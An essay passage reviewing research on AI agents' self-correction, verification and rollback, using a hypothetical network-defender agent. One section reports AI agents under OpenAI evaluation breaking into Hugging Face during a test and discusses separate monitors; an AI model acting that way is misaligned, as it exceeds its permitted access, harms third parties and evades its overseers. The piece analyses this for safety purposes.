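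The gap is easy to narrow. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With that addition, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 90% of the time instead of 57%, about as often as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Further training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot on a math test by 76%, although almost none of the examples were mathematical. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with.

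Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training examples are polished answers in which nobody makes an error and then corrects it. Most of these examples contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contains 30 such words in one collection of training data for reasoning models and 170 in another.

Tsui also found a cause inside two small models. He measured how their internal activity differed between an error in the user's message and the same error in the model's own reply. Subtracting that difference while the models processed their own errors made them correct themselves more often. Adding "Wait" barely changed this part of their activity, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

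This supports the counterargument, because an agent can add a word in almost no time. But an inserted error is more like a slip than a false belief, since the model usually knows the right answer. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to find the rest, though the test cannot establish that. Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in real use.

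### Models that recover in mid-answer

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing a multiplication with a division. The original model continued the solution with no hint that anything had changed. The table gives the share of grade-school problems that each model solved.

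| Model | Without an inserted error | With an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% |
| Nemo 12B | 88% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96% | 89% |

R1 recovered almost completely, and on harder competition problems it lost only about two percentage points. The two large models without reasoning training recovered in fewer than half the cases, which is still more than one would expect from the title of Huang and colleagues' paper. QwQ's ability was more fragile, and it solved only 24% of the problems when it had to continue a solution that another model had started.

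In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was calculating a worker's pay, and the inserted error put the overtime rate at 1.5 times the normal wage. The model used this rate for one step, then noted that the problem gave 1.2, and recalculated. The correct rate was available to the model throughout, just as the defender's decision is available to it when it writes the wrong blocking rule. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors may have been artificially easy to find, and they did not test errors that send the whole solution in a wrong direction.

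Their results largely agree with Tsui's. In both experiments, reasoning models recovered from most of the inserted errors, while smaller models without reasoning training usually continued without correcting them. The skeptical view of 2023 no longer holds for reasoning models, at least for slips.

### When a second look spoils right answers

An agent that rechecks its work doesn't know in advance which actions are wrong, so it can undo correct ones as well as fix mistakes. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by asking models to answer questions and then reconsider their answers without outside help.

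One task in Stav and colleagues' study was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them is hard, but a model can check a proposed solution by putting the values into the formula. Another task was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where checking an answer can take as much knowledge as finding it. The shares in the table are calculated from the study's reported outcomes.

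| Model | Formulas: wrong answers repaired | Formulas: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers repaired | Exam: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

The last row combines two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the formulas and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam.

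When the models reconsidered their answers on the formulas, they corrected at least half of the wrong ones and abandoned very few right ones. On the exam, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers, but their scores still rose a little because they had many more wrong answers to correct. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 11% to 13.5%.

An agent that is usually right has much more to lose. If e is the share of its decisions that are wrong, f the share of wrong ones that a second look repairs and s the share of right ones that it spoils, the second look reduces errors only if

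e × f > (1 − e) × s

The defender in the earlier examples gets 1% of its decisions wrong, so a second look reduces its errors only if it repairs wrong decisions at more than 99 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. In 1,000 decisions, the defender makes 10 errors. With DeepSeek V3.1's rates on the formulas, a second look would repair about seven of these and introduce five new ones. With Mistral's rates, it would repair five and introduce sixty.

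These rates come from tests in which the models were wrong much more often than 1% of the time, so they may not apply to a model that is right 99% of the time. Such a model may also be better at leaving right answers alone. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 97% of the formulas right at first, then corrected the rest and made none of the right ones wrong. But the calculation shows why an agent shouldn't reconsider every decision just because it has time to, and why it needs a check that rarely marks a correct action as wrong.

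The other tasks fit the same explanation. In a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, models tended to gain more from a second look at the puzzles whose answers two other language models had rated as easier to verify. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue, and no clue is simply correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The other four models improved on average, so Stav and colleagues regard Haiku's result as specific to that model and task.

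These results don't settle whether stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. They might, because the errors they still make are the difficult ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired all of its few wrong formulas. On reasoning puzzles that required a written answer, it repaired only 9% of its errors, the smallest share of the five models, but on multiple-choice puzzles it repaired 25%, the second largest.

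Stav and colleagues also did not compare a second look with a second attempt from scratch, so part of the gain may come from trying again rather than from noticing an error. This difference hardly matters when an agent only needs a better answer, but it matters when the agent has already acted, because the agent then has to know which action to reverse.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

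A model that judges its own work poorly can learn to judge it better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of three small Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) in two ways. One method rewarded the model for solving a mathematics problem. The other rewarded it only for judging correctly whether its own solution was right. A program determined whether each solution was right by comparing it with a reference answer.

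Training the smallest model to judge solutions improved both its judging and its solving, while training it to solve problems improved only its solving. Chen and colleagues also had the models judge solutions by a different model. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46% to 62% after training in judging but did not improve noticeably after training in solving. Both methods raised the largest model's accuracy by almost the same amount, from 64.5% to 69.5% and 68.8%. The claim that better problem-solvers don't become better judges is therefore much weaker for the largest model, at least on this measure.

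Training the models to judge also made them faster, so better error detection doesn't have to slow a model down. The largest model trained to judge solved 38.4% of the problems, about as many as the 38.9% solved by its counterpart trained to solve them, but it needed only a quarter as much text.

This answers part of the skeptical case, since language models can learn to check their own work better. But the models learned from reference answers, so they still needed an external check, during training rather than when they act. Training the network defender the same way would require many past scans whose true purpose investigators had established, and a rival could still try something unlike any of them.

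All of these experiments used models less capable than the best of October 2026. The test comparing a user's error with the model's own covers models up to Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, and it requires researchers to write the start of the model's reply, which most commercial systems don't allow. Stav and colleagues tested newer models. The trend from older models to reasoning models suggests that current systems find more of their own slips, but it is much weaker evidence that they find more of their false beliefs, because in almost all of these tests the model had every fact it needed.

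### When the goal itself is wrong

None of the experiments covers errors of purpose, because the researchers and the models applied the same standard for a right answer. An error of this kind happened outside the laboratory from 11 to 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face first picked up signs of the attack through AI-assisted detection and disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

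If an agent's goal requires a break-in, checking whether each step worked only makes the break-in more likely to succeed. The agent could find the error by comparing its actions with a rule against leaving the test, if such a rule exists and the agent gives it priority over its goal. A separate monitor that works from the operators' rules is a better judge than a second copy of the agent, which may have the same goal.

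A machine helped to find the attack, which gives the counterargument some support. But that machine belonged to the victim, and OpenAI reached its conclusion a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face also had strong reasons to make the attack public, whereas a rival state might prefer to retaliate without explaining what it had seen. Even if it complained, the defender might not believe it.

Speed helps differently with each kind of error. The table divides false beliefs according to whether the agent already has the evidence against them.

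| Error | What reveals it | Does more speed help? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A comparison of the action with the agent's own intention | Yes, if something prompts the comparison and it rarely condemns correct actions |
| False belief, with contrary evidence already in the log | A fresh look at the original evidence, without the labels the agent gave it | Yes, if the agent returns to that evidence; otherwise it may only become more certain, sooner |
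| False belief, without such evidence | New evidence from a sensor, a test or another party | Only once the evidence has arrived |
| Error of purpose | The principal, a rule that the principal set, or a complaint from someone affected | Hardly, for the agent that made the error; a separate monitor can use the speed |

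## What repeated checking and revision add

A fast agent can check a decision ten times while a slow one checks it once. The nine extra checks may catch an error that was visible but overlooked the first time. They won't help if the agent missed the error because it compares its decision with the same wrong belief every time.

Let b be the share of errors that the check can never reveal, d the chance that a single pass reveals any other error, and k the number of passes. An error that the check can reveal escapes all k passes with probability (1 − d)ᵏ, so the share of errors that the agent catches is

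(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − d)ᵏ)

With b = 0.3 and d = 0.6, the agent catches 42% of its errors after one pass, 59% after two and 69% after five, but never more than 70%. The second pass adds 17 percentage points, and the next eight combined add only 11. Fisher's formula for the progress of a fast coding model is the special case b = 0, so it climbs toward 100%.

An agent that becomes ten times faster also has to choose how to use the extra speed. Suppose it makes 10 decisions an hour, gets 1% wrong, checks each one once and spends nearly all its time checking. It misses 0.058 errors an hour. If it uses the extra speed to check each decision ten times, it misses 0.03 an hour. If it instead makes ten times as many decisions and still checks each one once, it misses 0.58 an hour. The counterargument is therefore much stronger for an agent that doesn't use its speed to make more decisions.

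The formula assumes that passes are independent, so an error that escaped the first is as easy to catch on the second. This overstates the benefit of repeated checking, because the errors that survive a check are mostly the ones it tends to miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a system that returns an answer only if every check accepts it. In one example, half the answers are right, the checks never reject a right answer, and one check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, ten of them would leave about six wrong answers in every million accepted. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, they leave about 18,000 in every million. Han used only simulated data and did not measure the effect in a real system.

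### False alarms

A check can also flag a correct decision as an error. Suppose each pass leaves 95% of correct decisions unflagged, and the agent reverses any decision flagged at least once. After ten passes, only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the correct decisions are left unchanged. In 1,000 decisions with 10 errors, one pass catches about 4 errors and raises 50 false alarms, while ten passes catch 7 errors and raise nearly 400 false alarms.

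The agent can avoid this by reversing a decision only when at least five of the ten passes flag it as wrong. If the passes are independent, it then reverses only about one right decision in 16,000 and still catches 58% of its errors, which is better than a single pass on both counts. This is the best case for repeated checking, and it depends entirely on the passes being independent.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested such votes with eight openly available models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote a solution one step at a time and then judged whether its answer was right. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and resumed from just before it. It repeated this until it accepted an answer, failed to find a faulty step or reached a limit on attempts. In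 some runs the model judged each answer nine times, and the researchers compared three ways of combining the verdicts.

| When the model revised its answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken in the end | Wrong answers repaired in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict was "wrong" (single check) | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine was "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
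| Most of nine were "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine were "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

If the nine verdicts had been independent, a majority vote would have flagged 88% of the wrong answers and accepted 86% of the right ones. The actual vote achieved about 70% on both, hardly better than a single check, evidently because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again.

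Further rounds of revision didn't improve the models' judgment either. In later rounds they flagged more of the wrong answers but recognized fewer of the right ones. Selection probably explains some of this, since right answers that a model easily recognizes leave the revision loop early.

The models were much better at correcting errors than at detecting them. When the researchers told them which answers were wrong, the same procedure raised accuracy by 20% to 40%.

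Samanta and colleagues then added a confidence safeguard for two kinds of run that broke right answers especially often. The break rate was 51% when the model flagged an answer but couldn't find a faulty step, and 77% when it used up its attempts. In both cases, the safeguard discards the revisions and restores the first answer. The models mostly lost accuracy without the safeguard but gained accuracy in nearly every round with it. The network defender could likewise leave a block in place if it keeps doubting the block but can't find a fault in its reasoning.

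The safeguard might not be enough for an agent that is rarely wrong. In the runs that ended with an accepted answer, the models changed 2.5% of correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.4% of wrong answers. At those rates, an agent that is right 99% of the time would make about 25 correct decisions wrong in every 1,000 and correct fewer than one error.

A model trained to repair errors can still break correct solutions. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a small model trained on 935 problems to revise wrong solutions and leave right ones unchanged. In a test, it fixed five solutions but made 26 correct ones wrong, and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 71.2%. The model had learned to solve each problem again instead of carefully editing the existing solution.

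### Replacing one error with another

An agent can correctly detect an error and still choose the wrong fix. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes when a language model receives a wrong answer, either from another model or from its own earlier attempt. The model can pass the error on, correct it, or reject it and give another wrong answer.

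Researchers tested five models on mathematics and science questions. In some tests, three copies of a model debated their answers over five rounds. In others, a single copy reviewed its own answer. In all 14 combinations of model, test and method that they analyzed, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The frequency of changes varied more. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed 9% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1%.

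Nilayam and colleagues counted every changed answer as a detected error, including changes that may have been random, so their measure may overstate detection. On competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, but its accuracy still rose from 37% to 45% over the debate. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change a test score, so a few good corrections are enough to raise it.

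In a conflict, the second wrong answer is a second wrong action. Suppose a share m of corrections are themselves wrong, and the agent notices each of these and tries again. One error then leads on average to

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

wrong actions, counting the original. With m = 0.53 this is about two, and with m = 0.84 about six. If the agent tries only once, it repairs far fewer errors than it notices. With m = 0.53, an agent that notices 70% of its errors corrects only 33% of them.

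These values of m come from hard questions, and some corrections in a conflict are much simpler. If the defender finds that it shouldn't have blocked a network, the obvious fix is to lift the block. But if it finds that it blamed the wrong network for a real attack, it has to identify the right one, which is a new problem with many wrong answers. It could lift the first block and wait before imposing another.

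### Revision with perfect feedback

Fast revision is most likely to work when a reliable program reports exactly what is wrong. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks that a program could check. One kind of task required a text with an exact word count and certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported how many words to add or remove and which phrases were missing, and the model could revise up to eight times. The table gives the share of these texts that met every requirement.

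| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for the counterargument. Two of the best models of summer 2026 failed more than nine times in ten at first and almost never after eight revisions. An agent with time for only one revision would have failed in most cases.

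Fisher's formula assumes that every pass removes the same share of the remaining error, but this wasn't true of either the best models or the weak ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's first revision fixed 29% of the failing texts, and its fourth fixed 75% of those still failing. Qwen3 14B's first revision fixed 3%, its fourth 1.5%, and its eighth none.

The weaker models often got stuck. Across the three kinds of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting the earlier conversation made two models that had begun to repeat themselves much more likely to write something new, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 percentage points.

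Skill at revising is also partly separate from skill at writing first drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than theirs. First-try accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for an agent that will have time to revise.

Jiang and colleagues left out incomplete feedback and changing environments, which are normal in a conflict. Their programs listed every remaining fault, and the requirements stayed the same while the model worked. The defender is unlikely to receive such a list, and a rival may do something new between two revisions.

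### How different the checker has to be

A second model can help only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge solutions by themselves, by other models in the same family and by models from other families. Their study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit as

share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

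which is roughly what a system gains by generating solutions until the checker accepts one. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves, larger within a family and largest across families. Better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their relatives. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's errors.

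One reason for the small gain from self-checking is that some models already checked their work unprompted. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for older families, so another check had less left to find.

A model may also be especially lenient toward its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, in a new conversation that didn't say which model had written them. Models accepted their own wrong answers more readily, even after adjustment for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. A new conversation is therefore not enough to make a model an independent checker of its own work.

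Using another company's model helps, but it doesn't make the errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

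This and Lu and colleagues' finding that strong models are the best checkers for models from other families can both be true, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. A strong checker gets fewer questions wrong, so it catches many of a weaker model's errors, even if the two give very similar wrong answers to the questions they both miss. Two strong agents have less to gain from checking each other.

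When models make the same errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so someone consulting all of them would often have had the right answer available without knowing which model to believe.

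Repeating the same question averages out random variation in a model's verdicts but doesn't correct a consistent misjudgment. Asking different questions may make the verdicts somewhat more independent with less computation. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick the successful one of two attempts at a computer task. Judging each pair sixteen times instead of once raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria raised it from about 76% to 78.3%, a similar gain with far less repetition.

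By the formula for repeated checks, adding a checker with different blind spots could catch many errors that repeating the same check would miss. If two checks each have b = 0.3 and d = 0.6, and their blind spots are independent, one pass of each catches 66% of errors, almost as many as ten passes of a single check. Five passes of each catch 91%, whereas a single check can't exceed 70% however often it is repeated. If both checks have the same blind spots, the 70% limit still applies.

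### Decisions with an external test

The usual reply to these results is that an agent should run a test when it can, rather than rely on its own or another model's opinion. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback. It found no convincing success in general tasks when the feedback came from a model merely prompted to criticize the answer. The result of a program test doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so it can reveal errors that the agent would miss on every pass.

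However, the test must check the work against something the agent didn't create, because an agent that writes its own test can build the same mistake into both the work and the test. In one of Kwok and colleagues' examples, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In one attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new query. In another, it created a new database instead of comparing the queries on the real one, and it failed the task.

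If a test program gives the same result every time it checks the same version, the agent needs to run it only once per version. The agent can then use its speed to revise and test again instead of repeating the same check.

Lu and colleagues found that checking helps most with logic puzzles and mathematics, and less with questions that depend on factual knowledge. Stav and colleagues found a similar difference between logical formulas and exam questions. Decisions in a conflict also differ in how easy they are to check.

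| Question the agent has to answer | Available test | What the test can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the blocking rule cover only the intended addresses? | Run the rule on sample traffic | Whether blocking those addresses is justified |
| Does a software patch close a security hole? | Repeat the attack on a patched copy of the system | Whether there is another way in |
| Did this order come from headquarters? | Verify its digital signature | Whether someone stole the signing key |
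| Is the target on the list of protected sites? | Compare its coordinates with the list | Whether the list is complete |
| Is this scan the start of an attack? | None, unless the evidence already distinguishes the two | What the rival intends |
| Will the rival treat a block as a hostile act? | None before the rival responds | How the rival's leaders will interpret it |

For the first four questions, a faster agent can test, revise and test again within seconds, and the evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggests that a strong model would use the time well. Whether the defender should have imposed the block at all depends on the last two questions. For those, the agent can collect more opinions from models that may share its misconceptions, or wait for evidence.

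## What it takes to reverse an action

Suppose the evidence finally arrives and the defender learns that the scan was harmless, so it should not have blocked the rival's network. The counterargument's third premise is that an agent that has found such an error can undo it about as fast as it made it.

Engineers call undoing "rollback", but they use the word for three different operations:

- resetting the agent, so that the defender drops its belief in an attack and everything it inferred from that belief
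- restoring a system that the agent controls, such as the defender's own firewall
- cancelling an effect on someone else, such as the payments that failed during the block or the alarm it set off on the rival's side

An agent can always reset itself, because its reasoning is data. An agent built on a language model works from a text containing its instructions, its reasoning so far and the results it has received. Deleting the end of this text returns the agent to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) contrasts an agent's beliefs, which it can always roll back, with its changes to the world, which it can roll back only in part.

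A reset takes almost no time, but it is safe only if a record of the agent's actions survives it. If the defender deletes the reasoning that led to the block and keeps no separate log, it has no record of the block. Long-term memory makes a full reset harder. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, found that when such an agent corrects a stored fact, it rarely re-examines the summaries it derived from the old version. The defender might correct its record of the scan and still act on a summary that lists the rival as an attacker.

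Restoring a system requires an intact earlier copy and permission to put it back. Undoing an effect on someone else may require their consent and is sometimes impossible.

Few researchers have built any of this for agents. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 expose any rollback mechanism. Those 27 include works on reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and, most rarely, undoing an outside effect such as a payment. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after bad data has got in, or what resources it takes. The sample is incomplete, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for rollback in several rounds, so it probably doesn't understate how much work exists.

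### Checkpoints and the output commit problem

The basic tool for restoring a system is a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Suppose the defender saves one at noon and logs every input after that. If it crashes 40 seconds later, it can return to its state just before the crash by loading the noon copy and replaying the log. If it went wrong 10 seconds after noon, it can stop the replay just before that point.

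Restoring a checkpoint resets the system, but not the recipients of anything it has sent since. Suppose that at ten seconds past noon the defender warns an allied government of an attack, then crashes before it has logged the decision. It restarts from the noon checkpoint. It may weigh the evidence again and conclude that there was no attack, since a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The ally would still have a warning that the defender has no record of sending.

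Engineers call this the output commit problem. Their rule is that a system must not release an output until it has saved enough to recover the state that produced it. So the defender writes its decision to permanent storage and sends the warning only after confirming that the record is safe. The delay is usually a small fraction of a second.

This rule ensures that the defender will remember its warning, but not that the warning was right. A stricter rule is to hold the output until the agent has finished checking it, and here speed supports the counterargument. An agent that can reread, test and revise a decision in two seconds can hold every warning for that long and fix the errors it finds before anyone outside sees them. A slow agent that needs half an hour for the same checks can't wait that long to warn of an attack.

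Holding an output for two seconds doesn't help if the evidence against it arrives ten minutes later. The agent then has to act on the evidence it has, and reverse the action afterward if it can.

### A saga that fails at its third step

Databases can undo a short job partway through by running it as a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Other users can't build on the changes until the transaction is complete, so cancelling it before then affects nobody else. This works badly for long jobs, because other users may have to wait until the transaction ends.

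In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga. A saga splits a job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating step. *Compensation* is a new action, such as a refund or an apology, that offsets an earlier one nobody can undo exactly. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts sagas for AI agents.

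Suppose the defender wants to patch a government server that handles payments from banks.

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell the banks that the server will be down for ten minutes | Tell the banks that it is available again |
| 2 | Shut the server down | Restart it |
| 3 | Install the patch | None, because the installation fails and changes nothing |

The installer rejects the patch. The defender restarts the server and then tells the banks that it is available. If the defender undid its steps in the original order, it would tell the banks first, and they would send payments to a server that was still off. At the end, the server is as it was before, but the banks have received two messages and postponed their payments unnecessarily.

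Compensating steps can also fail. If each one works 95% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that has to reverse six steps has a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of reversing them all. The number of steps depends on how fast the agent acts and how long it takes to find the error. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and finds an error after 18 seconds has made five more decisions by then. If they all build on the error, it has six steps to reverse, the same as an agent that makes ten decisions an hour and takes half an hour to find the error. If the fast agent takes three minutes instead, it has 51 steps to reverse and a 7% chance of reversing them all.

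A saga also lacks the main protection of a transaction. Each step takes effect immediately, so other parties can act on it before the system compensates for it.

### Sorting actions by how an agent can undo them

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes. The last column applies them to the network defender.

| Class | What undoing takes | Example from Zhai and colleagues | Example for the defender |
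|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing | Querying a database | Reading a log |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, then deleting it | Adding a rule to its own firewall before traffic arrives |
| Compensable | A new action that leaves an acceptable state | Sending an email, then a correction | Warning an ally of an attack |
| Irreversible | Nothing works, or the cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data | Revealing to the rival how it detects intruders |

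They call the read-only class "idempotent", which normally means only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a database is idempotent in that sense, so the name doesn't reliably indicate which actions are safe.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from these definitions that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action, not the agent. This is true almost by definition, but it matters for the counterargument because a faster agent can't unsend an email any more than a better planner can. To make undoing easier, engineers have to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or let the agent put off irreversible steps until late in a task.

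Zhai and colleagues also tested a method for undoing as little as possible. In simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, a user gave new instructions that conflicted with a compensable action the agent had already taken. The agent looked for the earliest such action, compensated for it and continued from just before that point. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 5.

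| What DeepSeek-V3 did after the change | Average rating | Completed actions discarded per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Followed it from then on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Undid the earliest conflict and continued | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Knew the final instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Selective undoing did about as well as starting over and discarded far less work. But neither method performed nearly as well as the agent that had the right instructions from the start, even though every tool was simulated and the user said exactly what had changed. An agent that has to find its own error would have a harder task.

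An action's class in the table can change over time. The defender can reverse a block that nobody has noticed, but can at best compensate for it once the rival's operators have reported it to their government. Fast correction can therefore help a great deal even when it doesn't improve the remedy, because the defender acts while a simple remedy still works.

An agent could also look for a way to undo an action before taking it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person wrote down which tools reverse which others, and how completely. Before each action that would change something, a program searched for a sequence of steps that would undo it, scored the sequence by its weakest step, and blocked the action if the score was below 0.8.

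In simulated customer-service tasks, refusing actions that can't be undone raised the average score in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and task type. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, while that of gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. A plausible explanation is that the refusals save weak agents from mistakes but stop strong agents from taking correct actions, though Kang and colleagues don't regard this as established. The score also doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented. Under such a rule, a defender might never block a real attacker, because the defender can't undo the attacker's reaction.

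### Agents that clean up after a failed task

Several agent systems of 2025 and 2026 can undo their own steps. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, treats each attempted repair as a transaction. According to Kang and colleagues, it saves a checkpoint and records each action on a stack. A fault-severity score then determines whether the system keeps the repair or an "undo agent" restores the earlier state. This setting is the most favorable for rollback because the agent controls the system it repairs, but the method works only if the score reflects the damage.

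SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, applies sagas to tasks that a user describes in words. A language model plans the whole task in advance, including a compensating step for each action, and turns the plan into a program. If something fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order, and the model may then write a new plan.

RAC, a system by Perera and colleagues, leaves less of the recovery to the language model. It logs every tool the agent uses. When a tool fails, a separate program retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative. If neither works, the program uses the log to work out the order of the completed steps and compensates for them in reverse. It then adds a summary of these events to the agent's context.

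Perera and colleagues compared these last two systems with an ordinary agent and with an agent whose instructions explained how to recover from failures. Each of the three simulated tasks involved a failure that the instructions didn't mention. In one task a machine broke down temporarily, and in another it broke down permanently. In the last, the agent had to book flights for three people one by one, and the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

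| System | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Third booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| RAC | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |

The table is weak evidence about which system is better. Each cell covers only three runs, and Perera and colleagues compared their own system with a version of SagaLLM that they had modified because the published code failed. The last column is more informative, because the agents left something behind in most runs even though every completed booking had a matching cancellation and nobody else was involved. With GPT-5.4, the more capable model, no system succeeded in any run. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations but say that firm conclusions need more results.

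A system that undoes actions at machine speed can also take far more steps than it needs. In an extra test of the permanent breakdown, Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM's computation. It replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating steps before it gave up. In a simulation this only wastes computing. If the network defender kept imposing and lifting blocks like this, its rival would have to interpret each change.

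On an easier set of simulated customer-service tasks, the recovery systems did much better. RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of the airline tasks, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent. But leaving a task to a human without causing side effects also counted as success, so SagaLLM could score 100% on the telecom tasks while completing only 2% of them. Stopping early is often the right choice for an agent that can't reverse its actions, but a network defender can't always hand an attack to someone else.

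If RAC finds no compensating step for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless tools, such as a print function, have no opposite. But irreversible actions have no opposite either, so RAC also treats the most dangerous tools as harmless. This gap matters more outside a simulation.

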